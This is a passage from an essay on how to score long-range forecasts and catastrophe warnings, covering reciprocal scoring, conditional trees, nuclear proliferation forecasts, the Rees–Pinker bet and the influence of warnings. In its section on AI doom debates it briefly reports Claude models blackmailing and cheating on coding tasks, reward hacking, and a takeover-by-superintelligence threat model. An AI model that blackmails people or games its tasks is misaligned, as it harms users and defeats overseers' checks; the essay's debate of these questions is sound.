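In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into separate teams, and paying each person by how close her forecast is to the other team's median. They argue that her best strategy is to work hard and report what she believes.

In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If they all give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody gains by switching, so the prize alone does not encourage careful work. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and everyone expects careful people to reach the same figure. Then the only way to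 match Anna is to do the modelling too.

In a fuller version, a forecaster cares about being right (with weight α) and about matching the average of the others (with weight π). Her best report is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's best guess at the others' average is also her best guess at the truth, so she reports her honest view.

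The argument fails when a forecaster thinks the others are wrong. If she believes the answer is 500 million, expects the others to say 100 million, and puts three times as much weight on matching them as on being right, she should report 200 million. Karger and colleagues answer that people with excellent records are unlikely to share a bias, and that large teams will find most of the relevant facts. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But this doesn't help a forecaster who has read the same articles as everyone else and draws a different conclusion.

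### Tests against real outcomes

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told a third that prizes would go to the best Brier scores, a third that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third that the winners would be drawn at random. On a scale where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with random prizes.

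On a second measure, which also tested how well people judged their own uncertainty, Brier scoring did slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51), and the difference was statistically significant. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the loss of accuracy insignificant, but that is true only of the main measure.

The experiment was also an easy test, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what really happened. Anyone trying to match them therefore had a good reason to predict what would really happen. A panel forecasting extinction by 2100 has no such prize to encourage accuracy.

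The other experiment came closer to real use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year and the next, and how much 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the totals. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. In a later survey, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

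The forecasters were much less accurate about the number of deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000. The actual figure, just under 379,000, was close to their 75th percentile, so they had not ruled it out. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The policy ranking is harder to check. Later research also found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people did little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the stay-at-home order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

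### When everybody makes the same mistake

The Covid-19 forecasts show the main weakness of reciprocal scoring, which is that people who read the same models and news stories can make the same mistake and be rewarded for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. But a well-known published figure can also be a Schelling point, even if it is wrong.

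Suppose a participant in the XPT had given AI a 50% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, while the median superforecaster gave 2.3%. Her Brier score would have been 0.25, compared with 0.95 for the median superforecaster. Under reciprocal scoring, she would have lost money for being so far from the group.

In their 2022 plan for judging existential risk, Karger and colleagues call such measures a "silver standard" and say that researchers should trust them only where they are shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict real outcomes. They suggest pairing every slow question with a reciprocal one, so that graders can later check how often the two scores agree. This is a good plan for questions about 2030, but questions about extinction will never receive a score based on the outcome.

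### Good predictors of opinion were less worried

The XPT also measured how well participants predicted one another's views. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best predictors gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the risk of extinction at 0.4% and the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

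One explanation is that people who can predict others' opinions have understood the arguments, and that this improves their own estimates. If so, the result is evidence that the risk is low.

The other explanation is that people assume others think roughly as they do. People whose own views are close to the average will then look more perceptive than people with extreme views.

How closeness is measured can also put worried people at a disadvantage. Suppose the group's median is 1%, one person believes 0.01%, another believes 30%, and each expects everyone else to agree with them. In percentage points, the first person is off by about 1 and the second by 29. By ratio, the first is off by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 30, so the second person is closer.

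Closeness to the average seems the better explanation, because Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The 38 resolved questions don't support the first explanation either, since accuracy on them was almost unrelated to worry. Even a perfect understanding of a group's beliefs is only as useful as those beliefs are accurate.

### Choosing early questions that would change a forecast

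The other approach still uses real outcomes but selects them more carefully. The XPT's short-run questions mostly failed to separate worried participants from unworried ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better questions by asking people which events would change their minds. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events, with the probability of each and the long-run risk if it happens.

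Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, and thinks that a warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if the catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. Of 10,000 such futures, 100 end in catastrophe, and the sign appears in 60 of them. It also appears in 990 of the other 9,900. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign should raise her estimate to 60 in 1,050, or 5.7%. Not seeing it by 2030 should lower her estimate to 40 in 8,950, or 0.45%.

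McCaslin and colleagues measure a question's "value of information" by how much the answer should improve the forecaster's log score on the long-run question, on average. If her estimate moves from p to q, the expected improvement is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is 0.054 if the sign appears and 0.0019 if it doesn't. She expects to see the sign 10.5% of the time, so the question is worth 0.105 × 0.054 + 0.895 × 0.0019, or about 0.0074. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.056. The question therefore removes about 13% of her uncertainty.

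| Possible sign by 2030 | Chance if catastrophe is coming | Chance if not | Risk if sign appears | Risk if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign above | 60% | 10% | 5.7% | 0.45% | 13% |
| A rare, dramatic event | 5% | 0.05% | 50% | 0.95% | 2.9% |
| A routine benchmark | 60% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The dramatic event would raise her estimate to 50%, but she thinks it has only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The benchmark result is hard to predict, but it would barely change her estimate either way.

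### Trees for AI risk

McCaslin and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.25% on average, then rated some of these questions and ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions due by 2030, the new ones removed nine times as much uncertainty on average as the popular ones. The comparison slightly favors the new questions, because quick ratings from the same eight people had helped to select them, while the popular ones were chosen by how many people had answered them.

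Even the best questions removed little uncertainty. The top one, which removed 6.3% of it, asked whether, by 2050, AI systems would cause more than a million deaths that no human intended and experts would then judge the world's response ineffective. The best question for 2030, which removed 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, voting or the internet. A famous bet about whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 removed 0.27%.

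One superforecaster accounted for most of the 3.6%, giving the event a 0.5% chance but saying it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The estimates were also unstable. Two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between July 2023 and the following spring, perhaps because of events in those months or because the exercise made them think harder.

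The measure depends entirely on what forecasters say they would do. A person can say that an event would make them ten times more worried, then find a reason not to change their mind when it happens, and nobody can check until the questions resolve. A related measure in the same study, the "value of discrimination", is more useful for grading two rival warners. It is the amount by which the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people. It can be negative, since some answers would push them further apart.

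### Forecasts scored 25 years later

Old long-range forecasts would be the most direct evidence if more were usable. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most forecasts in past exercises were too vague to judge or gave no level of confidence. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, but nobody can say whether the forecast was right because it gave no margin of error.

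A small study led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided these problems. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. For each of about 20 countries, participants gave the probability that it would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Three of the countries did: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

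Specialists in nuclear weapons had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other well-educated forecasters. They also gave fewer false alarms. When a specialist put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50%, the country did not do so 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Both groups overestimated proliferation, as Lugar's respondents did, but the specialists overestimated it less. This is good evidence against the idea that people who study a danger always overstate it more than outsiders do.

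Specialists were no better than the others at forecasting border changes. The 1997 group also forecast whether 40 borders or states would change through war, negotiation or secession, and nine did within 25 years. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups expected too little change. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on engineering that experts understand well, while the causes of secession are less clear.

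They also admit choosing slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period to give forecasters a fair chance. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. Someone who thought the probability was 3% and someone who thought it was 0.38% would both have answered zero.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

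| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better score so far because there has been no such attack. If one had occurred before 2007, they would have scored worse than the other group. The two groups agree about the next 75 years, so knowing which was more accurate up to 2022 doesn't help choose between their forecasts for 2097.

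### Whether anyone can validate a probability of extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this kind of evidence can't make forecasts of human extinction from AI reliable. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's orbit. AI forecasters have no past extinctions to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so they have only their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing this judgment as a number makes speculation look like measurement.

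*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a Metaculus employee, says that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. It recommends using probabilities alongside scenarios and other tools. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people will keep discussing existential risks anyway, and that recorded forecasts will at least show how their beliefs change.

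A track record on AI progress is useful, but so far it has revealed little about who is right on extinction. Even so, a government that refuses to write down its judgment of the risk is still making one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a $100 trillion loss. A government that weighs only expected costs and rejects the precaution is acting as though the risk were below 1 in 50,000. Stating the number lets other people challenge it, as Hellman argued about nuclear war.

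Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that nobody has validated either the AI experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. That doesn't matter for the $1 billion precaution, because both figures are far above the 1 in 50,000 risk that would justify it. But a $500 billion precaution would be worth buying only if the risk were above 1%. Only the experts' figure would justify it, and the government can't use any existing score to choose between the two figures.

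## Warnings right in kind but wrong in timing or form

To grade a warning, we need to know what would have made it wrong, and many warners never specify this. Other warnings are partly right because the danger does arrive, but in a different decade or from a different cause than the warner described.

### "Could," "soon" and 85 seconds to midnight

A warning that something "could" happen is compatible with almost any outcome. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* warned about "mirror life," cells built from mirror images of the molecules found in living things. It warned that such a cell "could plausibly evade normal controls on growth" and eventually kill people on a vast scale. Biologists might refute this by showing that mirror cells starve outside a laboratory. But no number of years without a disaster can refute it, because the warning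 gives no date.

"Soon" is slightly easier to grade, because readers would reject some meanings. Before looking up what happened, a grader can write down the shortest and longest periods an ordinary reader would accept, perhaps five and 20 years. A 1990 warning that something was coming "soon" was wrong under both periods if it still has not arrived. A similar warning from 2015 has failed only under the five-year period, so its grade should stay open.

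The Doomsday Clock has both problems, as well as the undefined scale that Scouras criticised. The artist Martyl Langsdorf first set it at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, partly because that "looked good to [her] eye," according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. A board of 18 experts now chooses the setting. In January 2026 they moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and gave several pages of reasons but no probability.

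The *Bulletin* calls the Clock "not a forecasting tool" in answers to common questions reprinted by Transcend. Rachel Bronson, then its president, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the setting is a judgment about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years.

The Doomsday Clock's settings do at least rank years by danger, and historians could test that ranking by making their own without seeing the settings. The setting for 1962 would be hard to defend. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis and moved back to 12 the following year, so read literally, it ranks January 2026 as more dangerous than October 1962. Scouras thinks the Clock has followed the broad trends in nuclear danger but can't reflect a short crisis. Midnight once meant nuclear war, but since 2007 the Clock has also covered climate change, for which Bronson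 admits it is much harder to say what "after midnight" would be.

### Whether anything could count against AI doom

The complaint that a warning can't be proved wrong is now common in arguments about AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes it against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have preferences alien to ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world.

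Barnett and colleagues want predictions about earlier systems, and they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" without such predictions. They agree that asking for a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

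The book's online appendix offers evidence, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are distinctly human, so the examples instead support a theory of "human drives."

Neither side is quite consistent. Suppose testers have a 90% chance of catching AI models misbehaving in these ways if the alien-drives theory is true, and a 60% chance if a rival theory is true. Catching them should then multiply the odds on alien drives by 1.5, and failing to catch them should have divided those odds by four. Anyone who raises the odds in the first case must have been willing to lower them in the second. We can't check whether Yudkowsky and Soares were, since the appendix explains behaviour that had already been seen. The human-drives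 theory can explain either result just as easily, because people are kind and also blackmail and cheat.

Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory would "most naturally predict" that we would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict that, it has failed a test, so it isn't unfalsifiable. They answer that Yudkowsky and Soares always say afterwards that their views were compatible with the new evidence.

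Yudkowsky had already replied to this kind of demand in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (March 2024). He imagines a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. The spokesman tells people to ignore elaborate theories and look at the data, since everyone who invested got back 144% of their money after two years. An epistemologist objects that this also relies on an assumption, that whatever produced the past returns will continue.

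He is right that an AI's good behaviour so far can't prove that it will behave well once nobody can stop it. But an investor who suspects a Ponzi scheme can ask to see the accounts and say in advance what honest accounts would look like. Barnett and colleagues want roughly the same from people who warn about AI.

Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares add that a prediction can only be tested against a rival, and both sides may expect capable, useful AI agents until those agents either kill everyone or don't. This is a fair point. In the XPT, too, worried and unworried forecasters gave similar short-run answers. The claim in the book's title is also falsifiable in principle, since it would be false if somebody built superintelligence and everyone lived. A more accurate complaint is that the theory makes few early predictions that differ from those of its strongest critics.

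### Seven defences for a failed forecast

Some experts make clear forecasts, get them wrong and still deny it. Philip Tetlock asked experts to explain their failures and listed seven defences in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts whose forecasts had failed found these defences more convincing than did those whose forecasts had succeeded. That is a reason for suspicion, but any of the seven can be true.

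| Defence | When a grader should accept it |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast were not met | The forecaster stated them beforehand, and records show that they were not met |
| An outside shock intervened | The forecast explicitly excluded such shocks, and the grader would also discount a success that depended on one |
| It almost happened | Independent evidence shows how close it came, and the grader also looks for successes that almost failed |
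| I was only off on timing | The original forecast gave later dates a real probability |
| The world is too unpredictable | The forecaster said so at the time and avoided confident probabilities |
| It was the right mistake to make | Never as a defence of accuracy, though it may justify the decision |
| Something unlikely happened | The forecaster gave a probability, and such surprises are about as common in the whole record as the forecasts implied |

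"It almost happened" can be a strong defence of a failed forecast. Some of Tetlock's experts had expected Canada to break up, and in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million. After that result, someone who had given a vote to leave a 50% chance looks better than someone who had given it 2%. Someone who had given it 98% still looks bad, because a near tie is poor support for near certainty. The close vote is also weaker support for the forecast that Canada would break up, because a vote to leave might not have ended in secession.

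People who warn of catastrophes most often need the timing defence, which is that they were right about the event but wrong about when it would happen. This defence is weak if the forecaster was confident about the date, and weaker if the date keeps moving, as it did in the predictions of climate apocalypse. To check it fairly, we need to know how much probability the forecaster originally gave each date.

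### Credit for nearly the right decade

Suppose a warner and a sceptic forecast when a catastrophe will happen. The warner gives 70% to the 2020s, 20% to the 2030s, 5% to the 2040s and 5% to "later or never." The sceptic gives 2%, 3%, 5% and 90%. The catastrophe happens in the 2030s.

If the only question is whether the catastrophe happens by 2030, the sceptic wins easily, with a Brier score of 0.0004 against the warner's 0.49. The warner wins when the whole forecast is judged by its log score, which uses the probability each gave to the correct decade. The warner gave that decade 20% and scores −1.61, while the sceptic gave it 3% and scores −3.51.

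The log score ignores how close the rest of the forecast was to what happened. A third forecaster who gave 5%, 20%, 5% and 70% would also get −1.61, though she thought the catastrophe would probably not happen before 2050.

The ranked probability score, which meteorologists use for outcomes that come in a natural order, gives a forecast credit for being close. For a warning about timing, it adds up the Brier scores for whether the event happens by dates such as 2030, 2040 and 2050. A lower total is better.

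| Question | Outcome | Warner's probability | Sceptic's probability | Warner's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030? | No | 70% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.0004 |
| By 2040? | Yes | 90% | 5% | 0.01 | 0.9025 |
| By 2050? | Yes | 95% | 10% | 0.0025 | 0.81 |
| Total | | | | 0.50 | 1.71 |

The warner does worse on the first question but better on the other two, by a larger margin. The third forecaster scores 1.06, so the ranked score distinguishes her from the warner, which the log score couldn't do.

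The warner doesn't always win this way. If the catastrophe had come in the 2040s, the two would have tied on the log score, since both gave that decade 5%. The sceptic would have won on the ranked score, 0.81 to 1.30, because the warner was so confident about the 2020s. If the catastrophe had never come, the sceptic would have won by 0.01 to 2.20.

We can use the same numbers to test the timing defence. If the 2020s pass without a catastrophe, the warner has 30 percentage points left, 20 of them on the 2030s. Her original forecast then implies a 67% chance of a catastrophe in the 2030s, so it would be unfair to accuse her of moving the date if she gives that figure. If the 2030s also pass without one, her figure for the 2040s should be 50%. If she says 70% instead, she has made a new forecast and should give a new reason for it.

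In 2030, though, after a decade without a catastrophe, a grader would have to report that the sceptic was ahead by about 3.3 to one. Only the catastrophe in the 2030s puts the warner ahead, by 6.7 to one overall. A grade given in 2030 is therefore provisional, though not mistaken.

### Storms in the wrong place

Weather forecasters have the same difficulty with location. Suppose a forecaster predicts a thunderstorm over one town and it hits the next town instead. If we check each town separately, she has made two errors, a false alarm in the first town and a miss in the second. A forecaster who predicted no storm anywhere has made only one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it means that a detailed and nearly correct forecast can score worse than a forecast of no storm.

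A common remedy is to compare neighbourhoods instead of single points. Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean proposed a well-known version for rainfall in 2008. For each town, we compare the share of a three-town neighbourhood that was forecast to have a storm with the share that had one. The forecaster's shares are now wrong for only two towns, the third and the sixth, and her total squared error is 0.22. The rival's shares are wrong for three towns, with a total squared error of 0.33, so the better forecaster now gets the better score.

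Checking a warning decade by decade creates the same double penalty. If a warner is certain a catastrophe will come in the 2020s and it comes in the 2030s, she gets a false alarm and a miss, while someone who said "never" gets only a miss. The ranked probability score avoids this.

The size of the neighbourhood within which a forecast counts as correct depends on what people need the forecast for. An error of one town may not matter to an airline planning a day's flights, but it matters to a mayor deciding which roads to close. If the neighbourhood is wide enough, nearly every forecast of rain counts as correct. A grader of catastrophe warnings should therefore choose the margin of error before checking the dates, and use the same margin for every forecaster.

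### A million casualties, cause disputed

Some warnings get the size and date of a catastrophe right but may be wrong about its cause. The astronomer Martin Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings going to charity. Rees fervently hoped to lose, according to *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two wrote together.

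Covid-19 was far deadlier than the bet required, and it came before the deadline. But the wording excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker says he would not have accepted a bet that included them. The outcome therefore depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts thought it was from an animal, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed to wait for clearer evidence.

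In 2022 Rees and Pinker chose a new test for their bet, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men who thinks Covid-19 probably began with a laboratory leak. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 public health agencies had said that a leak was more likely than not the origin. The question, taken from Metaculus (2020), resolved as "no," so Pinker won. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) called the original wager "too-vague-to-settle" and accepted that his victory would not resolve the scientific question.

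By then Pinker himself put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, and Rees also thought a leak had become more likely. Yet the final forecast on Metaculus was only 1%, because hardly anyone expected the agencies to take a position. Ridley found that some agencies on the list avoided the subject, one was Chinese and another no longer existed. The new test therefore settled the bet but provided almost no evidence about who had been right. If there was a 2% chance that two agencies would speak up after a leak, and no chance after a natural outbreak, their silence would move someone with even odds to only 50.5% in favour of a natural origin.

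The scientific evidence is still disputed. Within weeks of the deadline, the CIA concluded, with low confidence and no new evidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely (Fortune, 2025). That conclusion would not have counted, because the CIA isn't a health agency. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization reported that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, an article by 23 of the group's original members. Superforecasters polled for *Open Thread 446*, a blog post from August 2026, still favour a natural origin.

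How much credit Rees deserves depends on the origin of the virus. If it leaked from a lab, his warning was right in almost every respect. If it came from an animal, he deserves very little credit over Pinker, because they had never disagreed about natural pandemics. We also can't tell how likely Rees thought the event was. Someone who takes an even-money bet normally thinks they have at least a 50% chance of winning, but someone who wants to publicize a danger, and hopes to lose, might take the bet even if they think the chance is lower.

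### Early pictures of dangerous AI

Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their early warnings about AI, did not anticipate language models or predict that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly. Failing to predict something is a smaller fault than predicting the opposite, so a grader should first check whether Yudkowsky and Soares called language models unlikely or never mentioned them.

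The next step is to ask whether the argument depends on the part that was wrong. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that has the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Today's language models learn from human writing and usually understand what a request means, but this is no evidence against Bostrom's warning, because he wrote that the AI might understand what its programmers meant and not care. Evidence against it would be a model that reliably does what we meant, even when it could gain by doing something else.

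Barnett and colleagues accept a smaller version of this danger. They count "reward hacking," in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task, among the most plausible future risks because it already happens. So the older texts could reasonably get credit for warning that systems would meet a goal as written but not as intended, low marks for describing what kind of system would do this, and no mark yet for warning of extinction. A warning that gave no date can't get a mark for timing. Sceptics' predictions should be scored the same way, including the prediction that general-purpose AI would not arrive in our lifetimes.

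### Why graders of old predictions disagree

People who grade old technology predictions can reach very different results for the same forecaster. A widely repeated claim gives the inventor Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 86%, while the programmer Dan Luu puts it at about 7%. Luu traces the 86% to supporters who count 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct," meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, the figure is still 78%, so leniency about dates can explain only a small part of the gap. Most of it must come from how strictly the graders read the predictions and which ones they included.

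The researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers judge Kurzweil's predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that in the first round, which covered the predictions for 2009, they found slightly more than 10% impossible to decide. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment," and argued that even 30% correct would be well above chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 people returned 3,078 assessments in random order, with "Cannot Decide" as the middle of five options. The predictions for 2019 did considerably worse than those for 2009, though Armstrong suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have done worse still.

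The success rate depends on how we count unclear predictions. If 30 of 100 predictions are true, 60 are false and ten are unclear, the rate is 30% if we count the unclear ones as failures, 33% if we leave them out, and 40% if we count them as successes. Volunteers may also tend to agree with whatever they read. One suggested check is to show half of them "this technology will be everywhere" and the other half "this technology will not be everywhere." If 60% of each group agree, the wording has affected the result.

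Arb Research, a research consultancy, graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It left out their fiction, marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated how far it had departed from conventional wisdom at the time. That rating matters because anyone can achieve a high success rate by predicting the obvious, though it is hard to judge what was obvious once we know what happened. Heinlein also published comments in 1965 on predictions he had made in 1950, and one reader suspected that he had used a comment to change a prediction's meaning so that it looked right. Graders should use the meaning that readers would have understood in 1950.

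Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used the work of Arb and Armstrong to argue that the record of futurists seemed "fine." Dan Luu disagreed, using a sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. According to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, he thinks the record is quite bad and counts against current attempts to guide action by long-range prediction.

Luu's way of choosing futurists is better than picking people remembered for their successes, but fame is still a poor guide to who would have made careful forecasts. A panel of judges can at least show how much a forecast's grade depends on the judge. Open Philanthropy describes a panel of eight experts who independently graded 100 forecasts for the year 2000 on a five-point scale. When judges disagree widely about a prediction, the grader should publish the spread of grades instead of an average.

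### Choosing the weights first

Anyone who gives partial credit has to decide how much each part of a warning counts. Rees's warning had four parts: a biological disaster, a million casualties, a date and a human cause. Suppose Covid-19 came from an animal, so that he was wrong only about the cause. He gets 75% if all four parts count equally, but 30% if the cause counts for 70% and the others for 10% each. A grader who knows the outcome can therefore produce almost any grade by adjusting the weights.

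Scorers can set the weights partly by considering how people would have used the warning. The cause deserves most of the weight for an official deciding how strictly to regulate virus laboratories, but the size and date matter far more for one deciding how many masks to store.

Before grading a warning, the grader should decide which parts to score, what weight each gets, how far off a date can be, and how to treat unclear cases. If the outcome is already famous, people who have not seen the warnings should choose the weights. The grader should then score both the warnings and the sceptics' forecasts by these rules, and give little credit for any part that both sides expected. Any part a warning leaves out should earn no credit, because otherwise vague warnings will score better than precise ones.

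## Accurate warnings and influential warnings: the case of AI

Warnings about AI may have affected the risk they describe, because some of the people who took them seriously went on to found or fund AI companies. Nobody thinks that Martin Rees's bet with Steven Pinker had a similar effect on whether a virus would kill a million people. If one of those AI companies causes the catastrophe that the warnings described, the warnings will have been accurate, but they may also have helped cause it.

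A grader therefore needs two separate marks. Accuracy is whether the warner saw the danger. Influence is how much the warning changed the probability of the outcome:

influence = P(outcome if someone gives the warning) − P(outcome if nobody does)

A negative figure means that the warning made the outcome less likely. In the earlier example, the disaster had a 40% chance of happening if people ignored the forecaster and an 8% chance if they heeded her. If there was an even chance that people would listen, her warning cut the risk from 40% to 24%, so her influence was −16 percentage points.

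Warnings can have any combination of accuracy and influence. Molina and Rowland were right about CFCs, and governments acted on their warning. The forecasters of climate apocalypse whom Rode and Fischbeck studied were wrong about their dates, and emissions mostly kept rising despite their warnings. Accurate information can also have no influence because it never reaches the people who need it. According to Military History Now (2018), the British knew by the summer of 1942 that a Norwegian plant was sending heavy water, a material used in nuclear research, to only two German addresses, a physics institute and a quinine factory. This suggested that German work on a bomb was still experimental, but the British didn't tell the Americans, who were about to start building their own.

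| | Large influence | Little influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | Molina and Rowland on the ozone layer | British intelligence on German bomb research |
| **Inaccurate** | Fear of a German atomic bomb | Dated forecasts of climate apocalypse |

### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he and Leo Szilard had written, mainly because Szilard feared a German atomic bomb. The text appears in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*. Einstein and Szilard thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was almost certain to be possible soon, and that bombs were conceivable but "much less certain." They thought a bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. They asked Roosevelt to secure a supply of uranium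 and help pay for experiments.

In their 1939 letter to Roosevelt, Einstein and Szilard mentioned only that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines, and that a senior official's son worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. They did not state that Germany was building a bomb.

The letter's physics was right, although it doubted that aircraft could carry the bomb, and they did in 1945. The fear behind it, that Germany would build a bomb, was not borne out. By the end of 1942, Germany had concluded that an attempt would probably fail, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. It never set up an industrial programme like the American one. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger." Szilard gave no probability, so we can't tell whether he overestimated the danger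 or reasonably worried about an unlikely one.

People also disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum, on another page, calls it vital because Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in response. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that much would have changed without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible but not likely soon. The decisive push came from Britain, whose own committee thought a bomb would be much easier to build and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to tell the Americans. Officials then took the work away from the Uranium Committee and sped it up.

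Wellerstein's case seems stronger, since he shows that the work the letter started had nearly stalled. But he asks only about one letter, and fear of a German bomb extended far beyond it. Preston (2017) argues that this fear drove the Allies to build a bomb first, and that they didn't learn there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered. If ten people give the same warning and any one of them would have been enough, removing one would not change the outcome, even if the ten together decided it.

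Stories about influence also grow when they suit people. After the war, the US government slipped the letter into many early copies of its official report on the bomb. Wellerstein thinks the government wanted the endorsement of Einstein, a famous pacifist. The story also suited Einstein because it made him look more important.

### How fear of AI helped to found AI companies

When Demis Hassabis was raising money for DeepMind in 2010, a prominent AI researcher called his plan for general AI "just nonsense," according to Blockworks, a newsletter that draws on Sebastian Mallaby's book about the company. That December, Peter Thiel's Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind.

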